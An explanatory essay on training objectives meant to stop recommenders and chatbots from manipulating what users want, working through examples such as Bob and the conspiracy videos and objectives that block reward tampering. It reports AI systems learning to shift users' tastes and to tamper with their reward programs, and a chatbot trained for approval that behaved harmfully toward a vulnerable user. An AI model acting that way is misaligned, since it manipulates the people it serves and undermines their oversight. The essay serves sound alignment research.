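# How objectives meant to prevent AI manipulation depend on models of human preference change

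## Changing preferences and the incentive to influence them

An anti-manipulation objective is a training goal under which an AI system gains nothing by changing what people want. Researchers have proposed several, many of them for recommender systems, the software that picks the next video, post or song a person sees. The proposals share a difficulty, which is that telling whether a system has changed what someone wants requires an estimate of how that person's wants would have developed anyway. A preference-dynamics model provides this estimate by predicting a person's later preferences from their history and the system's actions.

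AI research has usually treated preferences as fixed, so that a system only has to learn them from a person's choices and satisfy them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gathers decades of findings from psychology and economics that contradict this picture. People come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when they had no firm view beforehand. They also plan to wait for a better reward, then take a worse one when it becomes available. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop in which preferences shape behaviour, but behaviour often comes first and the preference follows. A recommender that changes what someone watches may therefore change what they like, even if its designers cared only about viewing behaviour.

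*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) suggests that even a short conversation with a chatbot can shift the values people report. In the experiment, 200 American adults wrote advice on three real dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their values each time. For the second dilemma, some participants talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which was instructed not to recommend anything or promote any value. The rest read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. Relative to the readers, those who talked to a chatbot moved towards personal values such as achievement and away from social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the gap had nearly disappeared. It is debatable whether a shift that fades within one task counts as "preference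 change", but a good model of preference dynamics would have to predict both the shift and the fading.

### Why satisfying people can reward changing them

Engineers train many of these systems by reinforcement learning. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. A recommender's reward is usually a measure of engagement, such as clicks, and a chatbot's may be a rating from the user. The system's policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation. The planning horizon is the number of steps the total reward covers.

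A system trained to satisfy people's preferences can raise its total reward in two ways. It can get better at giving people what they want, or it can change people so that what they want is easier to give. The reward does not distinguish between the two. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) says that an incentive for a behaviour exists if the behaviour increases the reward during training. Its example is a recommender that makes its users more predictable, since predictable users are easier to keep engaged. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the system having a concept of manipulation.

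Chatbots raise the same worry. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for models that learn each user's tastes, but it lists among the dangers "preference laundering", in which the system's own objectives become the user's preferences over a long interaction. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) described a safety-trained chatbot that he and his colleagues trained further to earn a thumbs-up from users. The reward rose, but very rarely the chatbot also behaved harmfully, in one case towards a user whose stored profile mentioned a methamphetamine addiction. Winning a vulnerable person's approval differs slightly from changing what that person wants, but the incentive for both comes from rewarding the system for how users respond.

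### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has a single reward function that never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend it to people who do change. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- a set of states *s* of the outside world;
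- a set of preference states θ that the person may be in;
- a set of actions *a* open to the system;
- a reward function R_θ for each preference state, so that the same event can score differently depending on who the person has become;
- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next world state and the next preference state, given the current ones and the system's action.

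The last rule changes θ as well as *s*, so the system's actions can change the standard by which the person judges those actions.

Their main example is a man called Bob. At each step the system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. His two selves score the system's actions as follows.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracies |
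|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's scores, each given by Bob as he is at that step. This is roughly what a recommender does when it maximises clicks over time. If the system does nothing for H steps, the total is 10H. If it shows conspiracies at every step, the first scores −100, because ordinary Bob hates it, and each later one scores 100, for a total of 100H − 200. Doing nothing gives the higher total over one step (10 against −100) and over two (20 against 0), so the system leaves Bob alone. From three steps on, showing conspiracies gives the higher total, because the later scores outweigh the initial −100. The totals are 100 against 30 over three steps and 800 against 100 over ten.

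One might object that the scores in the example were chosen to produce this result. If Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score that first step far below −100, in proportion to how long he would stay one. Carroll and colleagues reply that the other Bob could raise his own scores to protect the life he now likes, ordinary Bob could respond, and the escalation would never stop. A more basic problem is that adding up the scores assumes the two Bobs use a common scale. Philosophers and economists have long argued about whether that makes sense even for one person at two different times.

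If one refuses to add scores across selves, the example has no agreed answer. Doing nothing at every step is best by ordinary Bob's scores, showing him conspiracies at every step is best by the conspiracy theorist's, and no policy is best by both. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous. In their second example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is energised she is glad of it and wants more. Many people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana, yet the two cases are mathematically identical. So even a perfect model of how preferences change would not identify which changes are manipulation, and somebody has to supply that judgement from outside the model.

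### Shorter horizons

Since influencing Bob only pays from the third step, an obvious remedy is to shorten the horizon. There is something to this. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for a simple class of cases with two preference states, no randomness and no way back once the person has changed. If the best average reward after the change exceeds the best average without it, then influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. (Bob falls just outside the theorem, because he reverts when left alone, but the logic is similar.)

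However, some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations later. A system that optimizes only one step ahead serves it every time, while a system with a longer horizon accounts for the later loss. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon also allows slower strategies, such as building up a habit over weeks, that a one-step system could never learn. Changing the horizon therefore replaces one kind of influence with another, and which horizon is better depends on the application.

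### What counts as an influence incentive

To say that a system influenced someone, one has to say relative to what. Carroll and colleagues compare it with a system that does nothing. More generally, the reference behaviour is a baseline policy, which might be inaction or might be recommending at random. Under the baseline, a person's preferences follow some path θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, or rather a probability distribution over such paths, since chance plays a part. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it produces a different distribution:

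P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_baseline), for every optimal policy π*.

The word "every" matters because if even one optimal policy leaves preferences on their baseline path, the objective creates no incentive to influence them, although a system might still happen to do so. For Bob, showing him conspiracies is the only optimal policy at any horizon above two, so the incentive exists.

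This definition is broader than some others. Earlier work counted an incentive only where changing the person's preferences was a means to the reward, so that a causal path ran from action through preferences to reward. Carroll and colleagues also count side effects. For example, an objective that rewards only randomness gives a system no reason to change anyone's preferences, but the random behaviour it produces may still shift them. The broader definition seems safer for judging what a system will do to people, though it is less informative about why.

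A neutral baseline is hard to define for a recommender, because its function is to show people something and "doing nothing" has no clear meaning. In the clickbait example the baseline is ordinary news, a choice that Carroll and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary. Similarly, the comparison group in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues also read AI-written text. A comparison with people who had seen no AI text might have produced a different number.

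### Seeing, doing and what would have happened

In a DR-MDP, the preference-dynamics model is the part of the transition rule that changes θ. Carroll and colleagues assume that this model is known. The assumption is fair for their purpose and even strengthens their argument, because if no objective works cleanly when one knows exactly how people change, not knowing won't help. But anyone who wants to build such a system can't assume this. Kanwal and Tran point out that preferences and beliefs are both hidden, so the system must infer them from what people do and say.

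It is unclear what θ should include. In practice, Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would return if run on that person today. The result includes moods, hunger and false beliefs along with preferences, so someone who turns down breakfast because he has just eaten would count as changed. Kanwal and Tran track beliefs separately from preferences, which at least makes it possible to distinguish misleading a person from changing what they care about.

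Learning the transition rule from data means answering one of three kinds of question, each harder than the last. The easiest kind is observational, such as how many people who saw conspiracy videos now believe the theories. The answer is weak evidence of the videos' effect, because a recommender tends to show them to people who were already inclined to believe the theories.

A question about intervention is about what happens if one shows people the videos, whatever their inclinations. Causal theorists write this intervention as do(*X* = *x*), meaning that one sets *X* to *x*, overriding whatever normally determines it. A randomised experiment can answer such a question. *Markov Decision Processes with Unobserved Confounders* explains that randomising is meant to remove the influence of unmeasured factors that affect both the action and the outcome.

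The hardest question is whether Bob, who saw the videos and now believes the theories, would believe them if the system had left him alone. His counterfactual preferences are the ones he would have had in that case. Nobody can observe them, because he did see the videos.

Suppose a platform shows conspiracy videos to a random half of its users. Afterwards, 30% of that half believe the theories, compared with 10% of the other half. One possibility is that 10% of people would have believed the theories anyway and the videos convert another 20%. Another is that the videos convert 30% and put off the 10% who would otherwise have believed. Both explanations fit the results exactly, and a larger sample would not distinguish them. But the videos changed the beliefs of 20% of viewers under the first explanation and 40% under the second. If Bob saw the videos and became a believer, the chance that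 he would have become one anyway is one in three under the first explanation and zero under the second.

A quantity is identified if the data and the stated assumptions together determine a single value for it. In this example, the experiment identifies the average effect, a rise of 20 percentage points, but not the share of people changed. If we also assume that the videos never put anybody off, the share is identified too, at 20%, but this experiment cannot test that assumption.

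The definition of an influence incentive compares distributions under two policies, so it requires only knowledge of the effects of interventions. Some of the objectives designed to remove the incentive require more. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) note in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that the effects their method relies on cannot be identified from experiments beyond a single time step without further assumptions.

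Anti-manipulation objectives fall into three families. Counterfactual objectives score the system using the preferences a person would have had under a baseline policy, which is meant to keep the system from raising its score by changing the person's actual preferences. Shift penalties keep the ordinary score but subtract from it when predicted preferences depart from those expected under the baseline. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed these penalties for recommenders in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Present-preference objectives score all future outcomes by what the person wants now, for instance by learning a model of their preferences and freezing it.

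## Counterfactual objectives and the prediction they require

Counterfactual objectives score a system as if the user's tastes had developed the way they would have under some default behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues set out a general version, the path-specific objective, and showed that several older proposals are special cases of it.

### Splitting the state

The designer first divides the system's environment into two parts. The delicate state, Z, contains whatever is both hard to assign a reward to and easy to manipulate, and the ordinary state, S, contains everything else. A user's political beliefs belong in Z, while the bandwidth a video uses belongs in S because the operator knows roughly what bandwidth costs.

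Farquhar and colleagues give several reasons why a reward may be hard to assign. There may be no defensible ranking of the possible values, as with political views, or there may be one that nobody trusts the designers to write down. Sometimes the law forbids the reward. For example, deliberately moving the price of an asset may be market manipulation. Some rewards are also impossible to enforce. If Z is the program that computes the system's reward, a system that rewrites the program also escapes any penalty for rewriting it.

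To score a candidate action *a*, the designer then does the following:

1. Choose a default action *ā*, and predict the path that the delicate state would follow after it. Call this path Z_ā.
2. Simulate how the ordinary state would develop after the real action *a*, with the delicate state held to the predicted path.
3. Add up the rewards along the way.

In symbols, if U is the total reward and π is the policy that the system expects to follow after this action,

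score(*a*) = E[ U(*a*, π, Z_ā) ].

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises E[ U(*a*, π, Z_a) ], where Z_a is the path that the delicate state actually takes after action *a*. The two objectives differ only in that subscript. (Strictly, a path-specific effect is the difference between this score and the default action's score, but subtracting a constant doesn't change which action is best.)

For Bob, the delicate state is which of his two selves he is at each step, and the natural default is for the system to do nothing. Bob stays ordinary if the system leaves him alone, so under the new objective ordinary Bob scores every step. Ten steps of conspiracy theories now score −1,000, compared with 800 under the ordinary objective. Doing nothing still scores 100, so the system leaves Bob alone however long the horizon.

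The general argument that this works uses causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows show what causally affects what among a system's decision, parts of the world and the reward. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define a system as having an instrumental control incentive over a variable if changing that variable is a means by which its decision affects the reward. They prove that such an incentive is possible only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision to the variable and on to the reward. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program that would gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, but has no incentive to control it if no move can bring it about. A path-specific objective removes the first part of the chain, from the decision to the variable. In the model that the system optimises,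 no arrow leads from its actions into Z, because Z has been replaced by a prediction made without reference to those actions.

### Three ways to fill in the prediction

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three sources for the predicted path. Each starts from the present state (sₜ, zₜ) and gives a value for the delicate state *n* steps later.

| Source | Value used for the delicate state | What the designer must know |
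|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | A draw from the states that a trusted policy π̄ would lead to | How preferences, and everything that affects them, respond to what π̄ does |
| Assumed drift rule | A draw from a rule for how the delicate state usually changes | How preferences tend to develop by themselves |
| Fixed present value | zₜ, unchanged | What the preferences are now, and that they would not have changed much |

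The baseline policy is the most principled choice and the most demanding, because it requires a full model of preference dynamics and a simulation of the surrounding system good enough to run the policy in. The other two options are shortcuts for designers who lack such a model. Even the fixed value requires measuring present preferences, which Farquhar and colleagues admit can be hard for psychological states.

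In a small example of fixing a value, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. If the person's position is delicate and the designer fixes it at its present value, the agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path however hard it pushes, so it takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the present value becomes "in the river" and the agent takes the short path.

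Farquhar and colleagues count this as a virtue, because the agent adapts to a changed world without having had a reason to change it. The virtue is more doubtful when the change is in a person's preferences. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he joins the platform. If the objective uses a fixed value for his preferences, the system keeps showing him the videos, since he currently values them at +100. A do-nothing baseline policy has the same result. The system correctly predicts that Bob would return to his ordinary self from the next step if it did nothing, but he is still a conspiracy theorist at the present step, so it shows him a video. The video keeps him a conspiracy theorist, and the same thing happens at every later step, so he never returns to his ordinary self.

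### Counterfactual reward functions

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyse a related proposal in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Their delicate state is the reward function, a program that a user corrects from time to time. A system that maximises whatever this program outputs may gain by tampering with it or avoiding the corrections. They propose that the system instead maximise the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed safe policy, designed to have little influence on the user. In the terms of path-specific objectives, the safe policy is the baseline policy and the resulting reward function is the predicted path.

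In one illustration of the counterfactual objective, a robot on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the robot's reward program initially rewards rocks by mistake. Visiting the user corrects the program, and two other squares on the grid flip the rewards for rocks and diamonds. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. The counterfactual objective instead uses the rewards that would have resulted from a safe policy, which here is to walk to the user and stay there. A robot that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would have led to a program rewarding diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

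To make that prediction, the system must be able to learn what causes the user's corrections, and those causes must work the same way under the safe policy as they do in real life. The system does not need a theory of how corrections reflect what the user truly wants, though a rival approach that infers the user's goals directly would. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues prove that the system's only remaining reason to influence the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. They warn that even this could go badly, for instance if the system forcefully interrogates the user to learn more.

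The proof assumes, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the system's own actions. That is reasonable for a program on a computer but false of a person's preferences, which affect what she does even when the system is switched off. Path-specific objectives drop this assumption and allow the delicate state to influence the ordinary state.

The two methods also differ in where the prediction starts. Path-specific objectives restart it from the present state at every decision, while a counterfactual reward function follows the safe policy from the beginning. The counterfactual reward function would protect the Bob who joined as a conspiracy theorist, because one step of doing nothing would have made him ordinary, and the system would use ordinary Bob's scores from then on. But it can also ignore a real change of mind if the change would not have happened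 under the safe policy. Suppose Diana's AI trainer nudges her once by accident and she discovers that she loves exercise. If the safe policy never nudges, the system goes on scoring her workouts as she would have if she had stayed on the sofa. Which starting point is better depends on whether one thinks the new preference deserves respect, which a prediction cannot determine.

### A simulated recommender

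Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each user type has some probability of clicking on each article type, and these probabilities are its preferences. At every step, the recommender, a small neural network, picks an article for each user in a sample. A click gives the recommender a reward of 1 and makes that type of user more loyal, meaning more likely to return. Users also become slightly more interested in the types of article they are shown, whether or not they click.

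The networks learn to predict users' interests, and every ten steps the best-scoring networks replace the worst. This favours networks whose users have become predictable, even though no single network plans to make them so. By default, the recommender gradually attracts predictable users to the platform and makes their tastes more predictable.

Farquhar and colleagues labelled preferences as delicate and loyalty as ordinary, on the view that a platform shouldn't try to change its users' tastes but may earn their loyalty with good service. They then recalculated the scores that determine which networks survive, using predicted preferences instead of actual ones. The fixed version used the preferences that users had at the start. The baseline-policy version simulated what users would have come to like if recommendations had been random. For the drift rule, they assumed that each user's preference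 for their favourite topic grows slightly at every step.

Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions reduced preference drift compared with the ordinary objective. Recommendations were about as accurate as before, loyalty developed as before, and training took less than 15% longer. The baseline policy did slightly better than the two shortcuts, but the people who wrote its prediction knew the rule by which the simulated users changed, an advantage it would lack in real life. It is therefore probably more interesting that the crude shortcuts came close to it.

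However, none of the three versions stopped the drift, which can happen even when the recommender has no incentive to change users. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because these users grow more interested in anything they see. Accurate recommendations cause more, because a recommender that has correctly identified someone's favourite topic will keep showing it.

### Stability

Removing the incentive to control preferences therefore protects people only if their preferences hold up when a system has no incentive to change them. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability. They compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which can be taken apart by pressing the right spots in the right way but survives being used as a mallet. The simulated users' tastes are not stable, because they shift under any treatment.

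Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, distinguishes instrumental control incentives from what he calls impact incentives, which also cover side effects. The baseline definition of an influence incentive covers side effects too, so an objective can pass the graph test and still create an influence incentive. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who would be radicalised by the content she currently finds most interesting. A system that gains nothing from radicalising her will still recommend that content because it is the most interesting available.

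Farquhar and colleagues accept that whether real preferences are stable is an empirical question and a matter of degree. They suggest that political beliefs might be stable, since most people can think critically and already face pressure from many directions. The chatbot experiment by Rahman and colleagues gives mixed evidence, since chatbots instructed to stay neutral still shifted the values people reported, but the shift soon faded. A single session also can't show the effect of daily influence. No experiment can prove stability in general, because some behaviour always remains untested, though one harmful example is enough to disprove it.

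### Does the prediction have to be accurate?

Nobody can say with much confidence what a particular person would have come to like under random recommendations, and experiments cannot in general identify the effects that a path-specific objective uses. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the objective removes the instrumental control incentive even if the prediction is wrong. The graph test for this incentive depends only on which arrows exist. As long as the prediction doesn't depend on the system's action, even indirectly, no path leads from the action through the delicate state to the reward.

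Suppose a designer makes the absurd prediction that every user loves gardening and always will. The recommender fills everyone's feed with gardening videos, and most people presumably leave. But making users love gardening would not raise its score, because the score is calculated as if they already did.

A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives a less far-fetched example. A site suggests five posts in a row, and a user who doesn't click on a suggestion leaves. Suggestions about cats get a click 50% of the time. The first suggestion about pandas gets a click only 40% of the time, but users who read it come to like pandas and click on every later panda post. Five panda posts get 2.0 clicks on average (0.4 × 5), while five cat posts get 0.97, so a system that maximises clicks shows pandas. If the designer makes the system calculate clicks as if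 the user's opinion of pandas never changed, the expected total for panda posts falls to 0.66, and the system shows cats. Its choice no longer depends on how strongly panda posts influence users, which is probably the hardest number to estimate.

### When the wrong things are on the list

The reply applies only to what the designer labelled as delicate state. Suppose a designer includes interest in topics in the delicate state, Z, but treats mood as ordinary state because nobody thought of it as a preference. Everitt and colleagues point out that more emotional users may be easier to predict, so a recommender may get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. The objective does not prevent this, because the recommender's actions can still affect clicks through mood.

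Suppose a calm user clicks on 10% of posts and an angry user clicks on 30%, whatever the topic. An infuriating post gets a click only 5% of the time, but it leaves the user angry for the next ten posts. Showing it and then ten normal posts gets 3.05 clicks on average, while showing a calm user eleven normal posts gets 1.1. Holding the user's interest in topics to its predicted path changes neither figure, so even if the prediction were perfect, the system would still gain clicks by making people angry.

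By changing a user's mood, the recommender can also change the interests that the designer meant to protect. Anger, for example, may make her more interested in politics. The path-specific objective doesn't reward the recommender for this change, because the method also cuts the arrows from ordinary state into delicate state. But the real user's interests can still change, because the system has an incentive to make her angry.

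Loyalty in the simulation is a similar case. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately classified it as ordinary, so their objective did not restrict its growth. If some of that loyalty were compulsive use, the same result would count as a failure.

The reply therefore depends on the causal diagram being correct. The designer must have labelled as delicate everything the system could profitably manipulate, and must have made the prediction independent of the action. Everitt and colleagues note that causal relationships are often easier to know because they follow from the design of a system and its objective. That is true of the second requirement, since engineers can check what their code feeds into the prediction. The first also depends on facts about people, such as whether anger makes them interested in politics, which engineers can't learn from their code. A missing arrow in these diagrams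 is a stronger assumption than an arrow, because it rules out an effect that an arrow would only allow.

### When the numbers are wrong

If the causal structure is right but the estimated numbers are wrong, the system has no incentive to change users' opinions but may still change them. In the panda example, the system needs to know how often users with their *original* opinion click on panda posts. Suppose the designer estimates this from the site's records, and half the panda suggestions in the records went to people whom earlier posts had already converted. The estimated click rate is then 70%, when the true rate is 40%. The system therefore predicts 1.94 clicks from five panda posts, shows them to everybody, and converts 40% of the people who see them. It does this even though no causal path from its choices to its objective runs through users' opinions, because the estimate counts the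 effect of past influence as part of users' original taste.

*Agent Incentives* anticipates this danger and says the click model must predict what the original user would do. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* suggests learning the model from users who have each seen only one post, or assuming that posts don't affect each other. The same commenter objects that posts plainly do affect each other, and that one post per user would leave a real platform with very little data.

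Armstrong and Gorman themselves raise a subtler problem, in which the trained model undoes a structure that looks right on paper. In their example, a mobile game matches a new player against a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, blames the weapon and buys one. To remove the manipulation, the designer holds the player's ranking of the weapons at its original value, in which a cheap longsword and a flashy, expensive mace rank equally. The player's knowledge of how to play stays in the ordinary state, since learning a game is harmless.

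A player who loses to a mace learns how to use maces and also comes to overrate them, while a player who loses to a longsword does neither. The system has to predict what players would buy if they had learned about maces but kept their original ranking of the weapons, and it has no data on such players. If its model attributes mace purchases to the ranking, the safeguard works. If its model attributes them to the knowledge, the system pushes maces as if there were no safeguard. Both models fit the data, and more data of the same kind would not help to choose between them. A large enough dataset might contain a few odd cases, such as an artist who never noticed which weapon was stronger and bought the mace for its looks, but the system would then base its treatment of every player on those cases.

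In the comments, Everitt agreed that a variable can lack a control incentive and still suffer side effects. Armstrong replied that the problem was more dangerous than that, because the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the ranking on purpose. He seems to be right about this case, because a system that uses knowledge as a proxy for the ranking looks the same to the player as one that targets the ranking directly. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues say it is still an open question when a system will use one variable as a proxy for another. They also note that graphs give only yes-or-no answers about how a system responds to its environment, so graphs are little help in judging whether a leak is trivial or serious.

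### Making the list longer

One way to address leaks and proxies is to treat more things as delicate, such as mood and knowledge of the game. Each addition makes the prediction harder, because the designer must now estimate, for example, what mood a user would have been in on a given day under random recommendations. It also removes a legitimate way for the system to be useful, since a system that gets no credit for what people learn has no incentive to teach them. The commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post took this process to its end and remarked that a designer who wants to go that far could more easily pick the player's opponents at random.

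Another option, which needs no list, is to cut the graph by time. *MONA* (2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", trains a system to optimise one step at a time and relies on approval to account for longer-term effects. The paper uses the same graph test to prove that such a system has a control incentive over the state its action immediately produces, but not over any later state. This result covers a person's later moods as well as their later tastes. It does not cover immediate effects, such as a headline making someone angry enough to click on it straight away.

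## Penalties on preference shift and objectives that use present preferences

Unlike counterfactual objectives, which leave a person's actual preferences out of the score, an objective with a shift penalty still rewards a recommender when users enjoy what they choose. The penalty reduces that reward if they enjoy it only because their tastes have changed.

### What the penalty measures

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* represents a user's preferences at step *t* as a list of numbers, u_t, and the features of the item the user chooses as another list, x_t. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results, written x_t · u_t, gives the item's value to the user. If the recommender follows policy π, the shift penalty is

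D = Σ_t E[ x_t · u_t(π) − x_t · u_t(baseline) ].

Here u_t(π) stands for the preferences the user has developed under π, and u_t(baseline) for those they would have developed under the baseline policy. Both terms measure the value of the items the user actually chose. The recommender maximises the total value under u_t(π) minus ν × D, where ν is a weight the designer picks.

Suppose a user chooses a video that he now values at 0.9 and would have valued at 0.3 under the baseline, so the penalty is 0.6. If the preference-dynamics model wrongly puts the baseline value at 0.8, the penalty falls to 0.1, because most of the recommender's influence is counted as natural preference change.

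The error can change what the recommender does. Suppose it could instead offer a documentary worth 0.5 to this user under either set of preferences, and the penalty weight is 0.75. With the correct baseline, the video scores 0.9 − 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, so the recommender chooses the documentary. With the wrong baseline, the video scores 0.825, so the recommender chooses the video and keeps changing the user's tastes. Raising the weight is a poor remedy, because it would have to exceed 4 before the recommender chose the documentary, and any weight above 1 rewards the recommender for making users enjoy their choices less.

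The 2022 paper uses two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences, which the paper describes as a very crude choice because people's tastes change even without a recommender. The second is meant to capture that natural change. Ideally, it would be how a user's preferences would change if the user could see and digest all the content on the platform. No such users exist, so the paper instead uses how preferences change under a recommender that picks content at random.

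If ν₁ and ν₂ are the weights on the two penalties, some algebra turns the whole objective into

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) × V(induced) + ν₁ × V(initial) + ν₂ × V(random),

where each V is the total value of the chosen items under one set of preferences. The penalised objective is therefore a weighted average of three opinions about the same choices. In the simulated training that tested the penalty, all three had equal weight. With those weights, a change in preferences that adds 3 points to V(induced) and leaves the other two alone still earns the recommender 1 point. Even a perfect model of the baseline would leave this part of the incentive in place.

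D is also not really a distance. It is zero if the recommender turns someone against jazz but never shows any jazz. It is negative if a user enjoys an item less than he would have under the baseline, and subtracting a negative penalty raises the score. The paper notes that other measures could replace D.

### Natural shifts and a hard constraint

With ν₂ at 1 and ν₁ at 0, only the opinion of the baseline user counts. Carroll and colleagues call this the natural-shifts objective. In the notation of DR-MDPs, the system maximises the expected value of

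Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_baseline) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

The natural-shifts objective scores events using every preference state the person might have reached by step *t* under the baseline, weighted by its probability. It closely resembles a path-specific objective with a baseline policy, but a path-specific objective uses the predicted preferences both to score events and to predict which events will happen. The natural-shifts objective uses them only for scoring, and what happens still depends on the person's actual preferences.

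A stricter option is to keep the ordinary score but allow only policies under which preferences develop exactly as they would under the baseline:

P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_baseline).

This constraint removes the influence incentive by definition. To apply it, a designer must predict the distribution of preference paths under the baseline and under every policy the system might consider. Like the definition of an influence incentive, the constraint concerns only distributions, so a randomised experiment could check the result if preferences can be measured. For the same reason, the constraint lets the system change which users develop which preferences, as long as the distribution stays the same. If 10% of otherwise similar users would come to believe conspiracy theories under the baseline, a recommender could keep those users from believing them and convince an equal number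 of others without violating the constraint.

No finite experiment can show that two distributions are exactly equal, so the designer would have to decide how much difference to tolerate. A constraint with no tolerance permits only the baseline policy in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider. A rule requiring all of a person's possible selves to agree is often just as restrictive. Diana's AI trainer, for instance, could never nudge her off the sofa.

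### Judging by present preferences

All of these objectives need a prediction of what people would have wanted under some other policy. It is tempting to avoid the prediction by finding out what a person wants today and judging everything by that. The initial-preference objective does this by maximising the expected value of

Σ_t R_θ₀(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),

where θ₀ is the person's preference state at the start. If later preferences don't count, the argument goes, the system has nothing to gain by changing them.

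This is close to a common way of training AI systems, in which engineers learn a model of someone's preferences and then train the system to score well on it. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained this way for a man called Charlie. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the engineers learn his preferences, the chatbot will probably encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

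The method also needs a model of how preferences change, starting with the measurement of θ₀, even if one attributes the problem above to Charlie's preferences rather than to the method.

### Reading preferences from past behaviour

Suppose a user clicked on 60 cooking videos in January and nothing else. In June she clicked on 20 cooking videos and 20 about politics. Cooking accounts for 80% of the clicks in her full history but only 50% of those in June. Which figure better describes her present preferences depends on how quickly her tastes change. Counting all her clicks equally amounts to using a preference-dynamics model in which preferences never change.

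The figure for June also depends on what the platform showed her. If 80% of her feed that month was about politics, then relative to each topic's share of the feed, she clicked on cooking four times as often as on politics. To infer preferences from clicks, a designer needs a choice model, which is an assumed rule that links a person's preferences at a given moment to their choices among the options shown.

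If the recommender has already been running for months, the designer may not want to preserve the preferences it has produced. The designer could instead try to infer what users wanted when they joined. Suppose 10% of new users already believe conspiracy theories, the recommender converts some of the rest, and nobody ever stops believing. If it converts 5% of the rest, someone who believes the theories now had a 69% chance of believing them on arrival. If it converts half of the rest, the chance is 18%. The user's present beliefs are the same in both cases, so the difference between the two estimates comes entirely from the model of preference change.

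*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* proposes to "turn back time" in this way with two neural networks. The first estimates a user's initial preferences from later choices, and the second uses that estimate to predict how they would have developed under a different recommender. Since the data never show the same user under both recommenders, the second network has to learn by reconstructing what users did under the one they had. The method is also limited because different estimates of a user's preferences can imply exactly the same choices.

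Another approach treats everything a user does as evidence about one fixed set of goals. Everitt and colleagues point out in their study of reward tampering that this approach depends heavily on the assumed link between goals and behaviour. The usual assumption is that people choose better options more often, but this need not hold for choices that the system has tampered with. The system also cannot learn the right link from its data, because the data never include the user's true goals.

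### Derek the poet

Even if the system measures θ₀ perfectly, it must still forecast the outcomes of its actions. Those outcomes usually depend on what the person does next, which depends on what the person wants by then.

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. He doesn't pursue this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If it does, he finds that he hates life as a poet and scores each further step of it at −10.

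An assistant that maximises Derek's initial preferences pushes him into poetry and encourages him forever, because he wanted to be a poet at the start. So an objective that gives no weight to later preferences can still create an incentive to change them. In this case, Derek starts out ambitious and ends up miserable. Carroll and colleagues show that the result can be arbitrarily bad by the person's later judgement.

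How well the assistant does this depends on its preference-dynamics model. If it assumed that Derek would stay as keen as he is today, it might expect one push to be enough. With a more accurate model, it would predict that he will want to give up and conclude that he needs constant encouragement. In this case the more accurate model is worse for Derek, because it helps the assistant pursue an aim he no longer has.

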